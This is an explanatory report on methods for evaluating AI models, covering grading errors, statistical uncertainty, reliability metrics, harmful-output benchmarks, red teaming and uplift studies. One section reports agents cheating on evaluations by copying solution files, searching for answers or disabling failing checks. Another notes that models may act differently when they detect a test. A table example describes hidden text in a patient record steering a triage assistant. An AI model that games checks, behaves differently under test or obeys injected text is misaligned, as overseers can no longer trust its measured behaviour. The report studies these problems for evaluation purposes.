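Suppose doctors regrade 100 answers and disagree with the judge on 10 of them. The effect on the average score depends on which way the errors go. If the judge passed five answers that the doctors failed and failed five that they passed, the average stays the same. If it passed nine bad answers and failed one good one, the score is eight points too high. The evaluator can subtract the eight points, and a method called prediction-powered inference builds on this kind of correction.

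Such a correction may not suit every model. If the judge gives long answers higher grades and Model B writes longer ones, the evaluator has to check each model's grades separately. Using several judges with different rubrics can help, though judges built on similar models may share faults.

Automatic grading can also influence which abilities get tested. A program can check a diagnosis much more easily than it can judge whether a model asked a frightened patient the right question. The network warns that this puts pressure on evaluators to test abilities that are easy to score, and it advises them to treat the decision to automate as a separate step in the design.

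### Running the evaluation and finding faults

The evaluator now writes the code, numbers each version and keeps the parts separate, so that they can replace the grader without changing the questions. The first runs should be small. If the software cuts off every answer after one line, a run on ten questions may reveal this before the evaluator pays to run 10,000.

During the full run, the evaluator keeps complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of how the judge graded each output. The evaluator should label the logs with the model version, the provider, the settings and the purpose of the run, so that no one later mistakes a debugging run for the final result.

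Some faults don't show up in an average score, so evaluators have to read transcripts, especially of failed and unusual answers. A transcript might show that a model misunderstood the instructions or gave a correct answer in a format that the grader could not process. In a large evaluation, another model can scan the transcripts for such problems, but people should check a sample of its work.

A provider may also be running a faulty or weakened copy of the model. The network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores. With two to five questions, an evaluator can spot a model that outputs nonsense, but that is far too few to detect a drop of five percentage points in its score. The evaluator could use a larger part of the tuning set to detect a drop that small.

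Another problem is that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. For instance, it might handle a note more cautiously if the note begins with "Question 14 of 200". If a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated, the evaluator should report this. But a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working on how to measure that.

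### Cheating on agent evaluations

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research blog post from NIST's centre for AI testing, reports that models sometimes pass agent evaluations without solving the task as intended. In these evaluations, a model usually gets tools and a task with several steps, such as repairing a program, and the grader checks the final result. Examples in the post include searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, and disabling the checks that a program was failing.

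Cheating makes a model's score overstate its ability. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, but the transcripts show that it copied a solution in six of them. The score of 50 per cent is too high, but counting those six as failures gives 44 per cent, which may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of them without copying. The best course is to remove the solution files and rerun those six tasks.

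Evaluators can limit cheating by switching off internet access when the task does not need it, isolating the test environment and scanning the transcripts. They also need to define what counts as cheating. A medical agent may reasonably look up a drug interaction online, for example, but not the answer key to the test. Cheating is itself worth reporting in a safety assessment, because an agent that disables a check in a test might also do so in real use.

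Some capability tests need their own containment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends limiting agents' network access and preparing ways to shut them down quickly.

### What a safety assessor still lacks

An evaluator who follows the network's document carefully gets a sound measurement of what a model can do on certain tasks. Assessing the safety of a product based on that model also requires work that the document doesn't cover.

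| Left out of the network's document | Question for the assessor | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and red-team tests | Can someone get round the safeguards? | Hidden text in a patient's record makes the assistant mark the patient "urgent" |
| Agent evaluations | What happens when the model uses tools over many steps? | An agent orders blood tests for the wrong patient |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely is the model to behave in a certain way? | The model invents a missing pulse reading |
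| Human uplift studies | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | Nurses with the assistant catch more urgent patients than nurses alone |
| Interpretation of results | What follows from the score? | The company decides whether 89 per cent is good enough to continue |

The document also leaves out specialists' assessments of whether a model can work at a professional level, and the newer field of open-world evaluations. Two NIST documents fill some of the gaps. AI 800-2 covers agent systems and the reporting of results, and the November draft covers uplift.

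The assessor must also estimate the probability of harm from a score. The assessor cannot use Model B's 89 per cent as the assistant's sensitivity in that calculation, because the figure comes from testing the model alone on benchmark questions.

An evaluator who underestimates a model's useful abilities may cause a buyer to miss a good product, while one who underestimates its dangerous abilities may lead a safety assessor to approve it without strong enough safeguards. A low score on a dangerous ability is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to raise it, so the assessor should ask for the elicitation records as well as the score.

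### AITE and hidden test data

A neutral organisation that holds the test data can make contamination less likely. On 24 July, NIST (2026) launched a programme for this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST keeps the test data from the public and from the models' developers.

People can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

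NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes the programme's first three tests, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. All three are for models that process both images and text. The programme began with results from a single model and will accept very few additional tests and models in the first of its four phases. NIST eventually wants to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but the road map gives no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and interest.

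The triage company could become a data provider by offering a set of patient notes. It would first have to protect the patients' privacy. NIST will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, and a hospital group with thousands of labelled notes might have a better chance than a small company.

NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many tests. A high score on genomics images is no reason to trust a model with triage notes. Hidden data makes it harder to follow the network's advice to read the test items, so outsiders have to trust NIST and the data provider that the questions are good.

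Keeping the test questions secret also doesn't fully prevent overfitting. A developer who submits repeated versions and keeps the changes that raise the score can gradually fit a model to questions they have never seen. NIST could reduce this by limiting the number of submissions or periodically replacing some of the data.

### TEVV-Athlon and tests built for a purpose

AITE gives many models the same test, whereas NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps an organisation build a test for its own needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August and accepted comments until 6 October.

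The framework has four stages. The stage names below come from *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), and the examples show how the triage company might use the stages.

- Articulate and organize: The company writes down what it wants to know, for example whether urgent patients reach a doctor sooner when nurses use the assistant.
- Define and construct: It decides what to measure, such as waiting times and missed patients, and designs the tests.
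- Apply and measure: It runs the tests, perhaps first on old notes and then on a few supervised shifts.
- Synthesize and interrogate: It interprets the results together and looks for weaknesses in them, such as having tested only on quiet days.

In NIST's terms, the company uses "events" and "tools" to test the system and produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. A supervised shift could be an event, and missed urgent patients could be the subject of a block. The terms are unfamiliar at first, but the order of work is sensible. The last stage also covers interpreting the results, which the network's document leaves out.

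The main argument for a purpose-built test is validity. The triage company can use notes from the hospitals it sells to, and it can measure whether patients are better off, which no public benchmark does. A private test is also less likely to become a target. Marks reports that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can become unreliable when people aim for it. If hospitals bought whichever model scored highest on a medical examination, suppliers would train their models for that examination, and the score would gradually become a poorer measure of medical ability.

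A common test lets buyers compare products. Suppose the triage company reports 94 per cent on its own test and a rival reports 96 per cent on another. The hospital cannot tell which assistant is better, because the rival may have used easier notes. A company that designs its own test also has an interest in passing it. Common tests cost each user less, and mistakes in them are more likely to be found because many people use them.

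Marks values the framework's flexibility and fears that organisations will turn it into another checklist. The concern is fair, but a buyer also needs protection from a flexible test that the seller designed. Asking the questions Marks suggests for any evaluation would help, especially what the testers did not test.

Public benchmarks are good enough to narrow a long list of candidate models to two or three, but the final choice of a triage assistant should depend on a test built for triage. A buyer who controls such a test can still use it to compare models. For example, a hospital can write one test from its own notes and run every vendor's assistant on it, provided that no vendor sees the notes beforehand.

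## Calculating the uncertainty of a result and reporting it

Suppose the triage company's evaluator tests a language model on 100 items, each a short patient note with a question about urgency. The model answers every item ten times, getting the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong each time (all the triage numbers are invented). Its score is 70 per cent, but the evaluator could calculate a margin of error of 2.8 points, 9 points or zero, depending on what they want to know and whether they do the calculation correctly.

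### Two kinds of accuracy

An accuracy figure can describe a model's results on one particular set of items or its likely results on a wider set, and evaluators often don't specify which they mean. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, define both. Their report, NIST AI 800-3, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed items in a benchmark and "generalised accuracy" for performance on all potential items similar to those. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model answers item *i* correctly on any one run, and the benchmark has *n* items, then:

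Benchmark accuracy = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Generalised accuracy = E[*p*]

E[*p*] is the average of *p* over the population of items that the benchmark represents. The share of correct answers is a reasonable estimate of both quantities, so the two estimates differ only in their margin of error.

A safety argument normally needs generalised accuracy, because future patients' notes will not be among the 100 in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the listed items matter. For example, a company might keep 30 notes that led to past accidents and require every new version of its product to get them right.

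Even generalised accuracy applies only to items similar to those tested. The usual calculation, set out for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), assumes that the items are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Benchmark makers more often collect whatever items they can find. If all 100 notes come from one city hospital, the margin of error does not account for differences between that hospital and a village clinic.

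### One score with three margins

An evaluator who treats the 1,000 answers as independent gets this margin for 95 per cent confidence:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 2.8 points

This is wrong for generalised accuracy, because nine of the ten answers to each item only repeat the first. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each item and then calculating the margin from the spread of those averages. In the example, the averages are seventy 1s and thirty 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.46:

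1.96 × 0.46 / √100 = 9.0 points

The interval for the wider set of notes therefore runs from 61 to 79 per cent. The first calculation would satisfy a buyer who wanted good evidence of at least 65 per cent, but the second would not.

For benchmark accuracy, the items stay the same however often the evaluator repeats the test, so only the variation between runs matters. With *K* runs of each item, the margin is:

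1.96 × √(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *K*) / *n*

Here every observed *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1, so the margin is zero and the test shows no sampling error for these exact items. Ten runs cannot prove that the model's answers never vary, but none of the 1,000 answers differed from the others on its item, so such variation probably occurs less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

The margin of 2.8 points would be right for a different model that had a 70 per cent chance of success on every item, because each of its answers would be new evidence. The evaluator can tell the two models apart only by looking at the results item by item.

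Repeated runs help most when a model's answers to the same item vary. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Running each item twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the spread between items.

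### Related items and paired comparisons

The same mistake occurs when different items resemble each other. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text. The correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that ignored this grouping.

The design effect, a formula from survey sampling, gives a quick estimate of how much correlation between answers reduces the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, defines it as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the average number of answers in a group and ρ is how strongly answers in the same group correlate. In its worked example, *m* is 10 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and 1,000 answers provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

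This could change the result of the triage company's test, in which the assistant passed with 400 urgent patients. Suppose 20 nurses wrote 20 of the notes each, and ρ is just 0.05 because each nurse has habits of phrasing. The design effect is then 1.95, so the 400 notes give about as much information as 205 independent ones. The lower end of the interval falls to 89.9 per cent, so the assistant fails.

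An evaluator can compare two models more precisely when both answer the same questions. Suppose Model A gets 86 per cent of 200 questions right and Model B gets 89 per cent, and they differ on only ten questions, of which B gets eight right and A gets two. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the three-point difference is 6.5 points. Calculating from the differences on each question reduces it to 3.1 points, which is still slightly larger than the difference, so the result does not quite show that B is the better model.

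### Ability, difficulty and chance

NIST's report recommends that evaluators consider a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. It explains each answer by the language model's ability, the item's difficulty and chance on that particular run. In its simplest form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 2. Each run is like tossing a coin weighted to that chance, so the same model can answer the same item differently on two runs.

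The method is "mixed" because the evaluator estimates a separate ability for each language model but assumes that the items' difficulties follow a distribution, usually a bell curve. This distribution also describes items that nobody has written yet, so the evaluator can calculate generalised accuracy as the average chance of success over the distribution. When several language models answer the same items, their combined results show which items are hard.

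In *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of decisions in mass-casualty emergencies, each language model answered every question nine times, once for each combination of three prompts and three syntax variations. The analysis accounted for differences between questions and between syntax types instead of treating the nine answers as independent.

Keller and colleagues compared GLMMs with a simple average and with a "regression-free" method, which averages repeated runs without fitting a statistical model. They used simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The accuracy estimates were similar, but the margins of error differed, as the GPQA-Diamond results in NIST's *New Report* show.

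| Method | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free, with repeated runs | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not in the comparison | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore correctly show that one model did better on the benchmark's questions without being good evidence that it would do better on new ones.

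The analysis also found that the difficulty labels question writers had given GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied more from question to question on the task with word problems about tables, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the task about logical fallacies.

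The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty curve. The invented model, which is always right or always wrong, would fit a bell curve badly. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check such assumptions. For one model and 100 items, averaging by item is probably good enough, and a GLMM becomes more useful with many models or prompts. The two approaches are closely related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives the paired comparison as a special case of a mixed model and, under one further assumption, derives the correction for grouped items as well.

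### Consistency between runs

Variation between runs makes an average harder to estimate, but it may also matter to users in itself. Suppose two agents each succeed 70 per cent of the time on a set of 100 tasks. One always completes the same 70 tasks, while the other completes each task in seven runs out of ten. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that average accuracy hides this difference and that evaluators should measure reliability separately.

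They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and processing files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Agents attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the researchers could set it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They calculated twelve metrics:

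- Four measure consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same.
- Three measure robustness to tool failures, new formats and reworded instructions.
- Three measure predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Two measure safety, in the narrow sense of how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violation is.

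Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the original study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The published version covers 15 models. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, their accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved slightly on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some performed considerably worse when the instructions were reworded.

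Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. For each task it is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always completes the same 70 tasks and fails the rest scores 1, while one that completes every task seven times in ten scores 0.16. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent in the study scores 0.80, mainly because it fails most tasks on every run.

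The argument from safety engineering is that designers have to know how a system will behave before they can protect people from its failures. Flight-control software must respond the same way each time, and aviation regulators set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An operator can find the tasks an agent always fails at and give them to a person, but has to check everything if the failures occur on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone.

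That conclusion is convincing for an agent that gets one attempt. But repeated runs can correct random errors. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of judging a note correctly on each run, independently of the other runs, the majority answer from 11 runs is right 92 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help if the model misses the same heart attack on every run. A triage company would need to find that kind of error before release, and the average score would not reveal it.

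The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is less certain than the case for measuring reliability. The two scales are not directly comparable, and robustness was already near its maximum for most agents, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. The study also used only two benchmarks, one software set-up for each, and a language model to judge rule violations. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. The researchers doubt that projection because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99 per cent.

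The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Safety risk is calculated as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, the same two components that make up risk in the European risk management draft.

### What a report has to state

NIST's draft AI 800-2 has practices for statistical analysis, for sharing details and data, and for qualifying claims. Miller and the Princeton researchers suggest further contents. Taken together with the earlier steps of an evaluation, their advice implies that another person needs at least the following to reuse a result:

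- the purpose of the test, and whether the score is benchmark or generalised accuracy
- the exact model version, provider, settings and tools, with the date
- the number and source of the items, any groups among them, and every exclusion with its reason
- the number of runs per item and how the evaluator combined them
- the full prompts, and how scores changed when the wording changed
- the elicitation record, including rejected configurations and the items used for tuning
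- the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals and the known errors of any automatic grader
- the margin of error and the formula behind it
- results for each item and, where privacy and security allow, the transcripts
- the uses to which the result does not extend

The table shows how a missing detail can mislead someone who reads only that the model "scored 70 per cent". Each row is a separate scenario.

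| Missing detail | What the evaluator did | Reading without it | Reading with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Asked 100 items ten times each | 1,000 answers, so 70% ± 2.8 | 70% ± 9 for similar notes |
| Prompts | Tried a second wording, which scored 62% | The model scores 70% however the developer words the instructions | The score depends on the wording |
| Elicitation | Chose the best of 20 prompts on the same 100 items | 70% is a fair forecast for new notes | The true rate may be nearer 61% |
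| Exclusions | Dropped 20 more items that the model refused | The model handled 70% of the notes | It handled 70 of 120, or 58% |

The figure of 61 per cent assumes that all 20 prompts were equally good and that their results varied independently.

Excluding tasks can be proper. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks, and a reader who did not know about the exclusion could mistake the difference for better agents. They reported the exclusion and compared both sets of tasks.

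Publishing the formula for a score lets readers find errors that they could not find from the scores alone. The preprint of the Princeton study used a formula for outcome consistency that gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

Some of this information may later have a standard format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates for describing datasets and models, and NIST plans to submit the finished text to the American committee that takes part in SC 42. The draft does not cover whole systems, so the triage company could use it for the language model but not for the assistant. It also warns that published evaluation results can help malicious users as well as buyers, which is a good reason to withhold some transcripts but not the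 number of runs.

### Whether evaluators can afford it

Small evaluators may not be able to afford ten runs of every evaluation or a statistician. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Much of the work takes little effort, however. An evaluator who already has the 1,000 answers can correct the margin from 2.8 points to 9 without collecting more. *evalci* (2026) provides a software library for such calculations and describes every routine in it as decades old. Writing down the prompts and exclusions takes some time, but far less than reconstructing them later.

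Items and runs account for most of the expense, so evaluators need to decide how to divide their budget between them. If a model is right about 70 per cent of the time and the budget allows 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 independent items once each gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. Asking 100 items ten times each can give a margin of 9 points. Evaluators who want to measure generalised accuracy should therefore usually add items before adding runs. The exception is when items are more expensive than runs, as with patient notes that doctors have to label. Evaluators also need more than one run of each item to check whether the model answers consistently.

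Better statistical methods can reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tests a method that pools information across tasks to estimate, from five trials per task, how a model would do over 60 attempts. On GPQA, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for a simple calculation from each task's success rate. On two much smaller sets of tasks, the error was about 5 and 7 points, so the method does not make up for having too few tasks.

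For long agent tasks, even five runs may be too expensive. The evaluator can run fewer, report the wide margin of error and make a weaker claim. The triage company can repeat runs more easily, because running the assistant on a note again costs much less than labelling a note. With a budget of 1,000 answers, it could run all 400 urgent notes once to estimate how many urgent patients the assistant catches, then run 100 of them six more times to estimate how often its label changes.

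## Testing safeguards, harmful output and misuse

The supplier of the language model in the triage assistant also offers it to the public as a chatbot. Someone with a sprained ankle could ask the chatbot which symptoms to describe at the hospital to be seen first. If many people did this, patients with real emergencies would wait longer. A safety assessor needs to know how serious that risk is and can measure it only by testing the model's behaviour, so safety standards and capability assessment standards both apply.

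### Four questions about one harm

The table separates four questions that people often treat as one. All the results are invented.

| Question | Test | Result for queue-jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Capability test with the safeguards off | Convincing advice in 95 of 100 requests |
| Does it tend to do it? | Propensity test in ordinary conversations | Suggests exaggerating in 1 of 1,000 chats about waiting times |
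| Do the safeguards stop it? | Safeguard test | Convincing advice in 10 of 100 requests |
| Does it help a person do it? | Uplift study | 12 of 40 people succeed with the model, 8 of 40 without it |

A developer could mislead readers by publishing any one of these rows alone, even though each is accurate. The 95 in the capability test could exaggerate the danger, because the same advice may be on the first page of a web search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore defines uplift relative to a "status quo" such as an internet search. The safeguard result could make the model look safer than it is, because someone who rephrases the request ten times would get an answer about 65 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent.

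### Propensity tests

In a propensity test, the tester creates ordinary situations in which the model has an opportunity to do something harmful but nobody asks it to. The tester runs each one many times and counts how often the harmful behaviour occurs. Capability elicitation would spoil this test, because if a prompt pushes the model towards the behaviour, the tester can't tell what the model would do without it.

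Government guidance on incidents makes a similar distinction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. For example, if a hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list and it deletes patients from the list, that is a matter of propensity, because the hospital set the goal but did not ask for the deletion. It would be misuse if a hacker had told the agent to delete them.

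Even a low rate of harmful output matters when many people use a model. If a model suggests exaggerating in 1 of every 1,000 chats about waiting times, a million such chats would include about 1,000 of these suggestions. Yet a test of 1,000 chats would include none about 37 per cent of the time.

### AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers

A tester can check safeguards with a fixed set of prompts. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, works this way. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024 and covers twelve categories of hazard:

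- The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- The non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, privacy violations, defamation and intellectual property violations.
- The contextual hazards, which are acceptable in some products, are sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

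The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts, about 1,000 for each category. Developers can practise on a separate set. The prompts imitate ordinary users, including some who have bad intentions or are in distress, but not skilled attackers. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. Several language models trained for the purpose judge whether each answer violates the benchmark's written rules.

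Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference system based on openly available models. The last column of the table uses an invented figure of 240 violating answers for the reference system.

| Grade | Rate of violating answers | Violating answers among 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
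| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

A grade of "Good" therefore means that a chatbot does about as well as the reference system. The risk may still be unacceptable, because the reference rate was not based on a limit on harm. The prompts are also not a random sample of what people ask, so a chatbot with 2 per cent violating answers in the test may have a different rate in real use.

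Errors by the grading models matter most for the safest chatbots. Suppose the graders wrongly flag 1 in 200 harmless answers. A chatbot that gave 12,000 answers, all harmless, would appear to have 60 violations and miss the top grade. A chatbot that refused every request could get the top grade while being useless, so a buyer also needs a test of how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions.

AILuminate suits the public chatbot better than the triage assistant, because medical judgement is a potential hazard in a general-purpose chatbot but is the assistant's purpose. The benchmark also provides little evidence about how either system handles an attacker who keeps trying over a long conversation, so testers need red teaming for that.

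### The ISO/IEC drafts on generative AI and red teaming

SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for tests like these. It covers the quality of generative AI systems that respond to text prompts with text. According to the news site SmartCitiesWorld, Singapore proposed the standard, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. SC 42 discussed it at its plenary in Singapore in April 2026. The proposal builds on Singapore's own testing tools, including its AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing language model applications. It is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

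MLCommons, which is helping to write the standard, says the standard's main question is what makes a benchmark useful. The consortium has practical experience with this, but it also has an interest in the answer because it publishes benchmarks, including AILuminate, that the standard could favour. Other committee members should check that a benchmark built differently from AILuminate could also meet the requirements.

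The separate project on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is also at an early stage, so no company can yet claim to comply with part 7 or part 8. The two parts seem to overlap. It would make sense for part 7 to explain how to organise a red-team test and for part 8 to refer to that explanation.

Red teaming is meant to find weaknesses, whereas a benchmark estimates how often known kinds of failure occur. SmartCitiesWorld describes red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, but for generative AI it also includes attempts to get harmful text from a model. If a red team finds three ways round the safeguards, the developer has three problems to fix but can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the team was deliberately looking for failures.

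A red-team test needs a defined scope and attacker. For the triage assistant, the scope could be attempts to change a patient's label, and the attacker could be a patient with no technical skill or a staff member with access to the records. The company also decides how long the testers have, which information they get and when they must stop. These choices strongly affect the result. Two testers who find nothing in an afternoon provide much weaker evidence that the safeguards work than ten specialists who find nothing in a month.

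The test report should state the testers' skills, hours and access, the version of the system they tested, and what they did not try. It should also rank the findings by possible harm. After a fix, the team tests again, because blocking one wording of a prompt may not block a similar one. The developer can publish a summary and share the details only with people who need them to fix the problem or judge the risk.

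### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public uplift study in a biology laboratory. It tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless substitute.

The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and internet access, and 76 to a control group with internet access only. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

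The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use leading models from three companies without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. They got goals but no instructions and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

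The researchers could not blind the participants, because people know when they are using a chatbot. They blinded the assessors instead. Two couriers collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them, so the assessors measuring the samples did not know which group each came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the control group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have greatly reduced success or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and 19 per cent without them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

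Partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis chosen after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

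These results are decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a very large uplift over eight weeks, but weak evidence about later models, more skilled users or people who have longer to practise.

### Why studies disagree

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, had a very different result. Access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The headline figure is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, since going from 5 to 17 per cent makes a correct answer about three and a half times as likely. The 1.4 from the laboratory study is a different measure, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

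Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A participant working on a computer can sometimes copy a model's answer straight into the answer box, while a participant in the laboratory also has to keep cells alive. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The effect was uneven even on a computer, and on one virology benchmark with long answers, the control group scored slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.53.

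Many other studies were small. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes one laboratory study with eight participants and another with ten. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An OpenAI trial with 100 participants in 2024 found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. A later trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show a clear trend.

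Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's institute applies it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, measured without human participants.

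### A small study of queue-jumping

Suppose an evaluator recruits 80 healthy volunteers and asks each to persuade a triage nurse that a sprained ankle is urgent. Half can use the chatbot and the internet, and half can use only the internet. The nurse doesn't know which group each volunteer is in. Of the 40 volunteers with the chatbot, 12 succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without it. These are the invented figures from the first table.

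The chatbot group did 50 per cent better in relative terms, or 10 percentage points in absolute terms. The margin of error on the difference for 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) = 18.9 points

The interval runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, so the chatbot could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. If it made no difference, chance alone would give the chatbot group a lead of at least four successes about 22 per cent of the time. The lead would have disappeared if two more people in the chatbot group had failed and two more in the control group had succeeded.

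If the true rates in two groups were 20 and 30 per cent, the evaluator would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter level of 0.005 for new claims about causes, which would raise the number to about 490.

The stricter significance level makes false alarms less likely. In a safety assessment, however, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm, and a strict level makes it easier for a developer to announce "no significant uplift". A developer could also get that result by running a study too small to detect a real effect.

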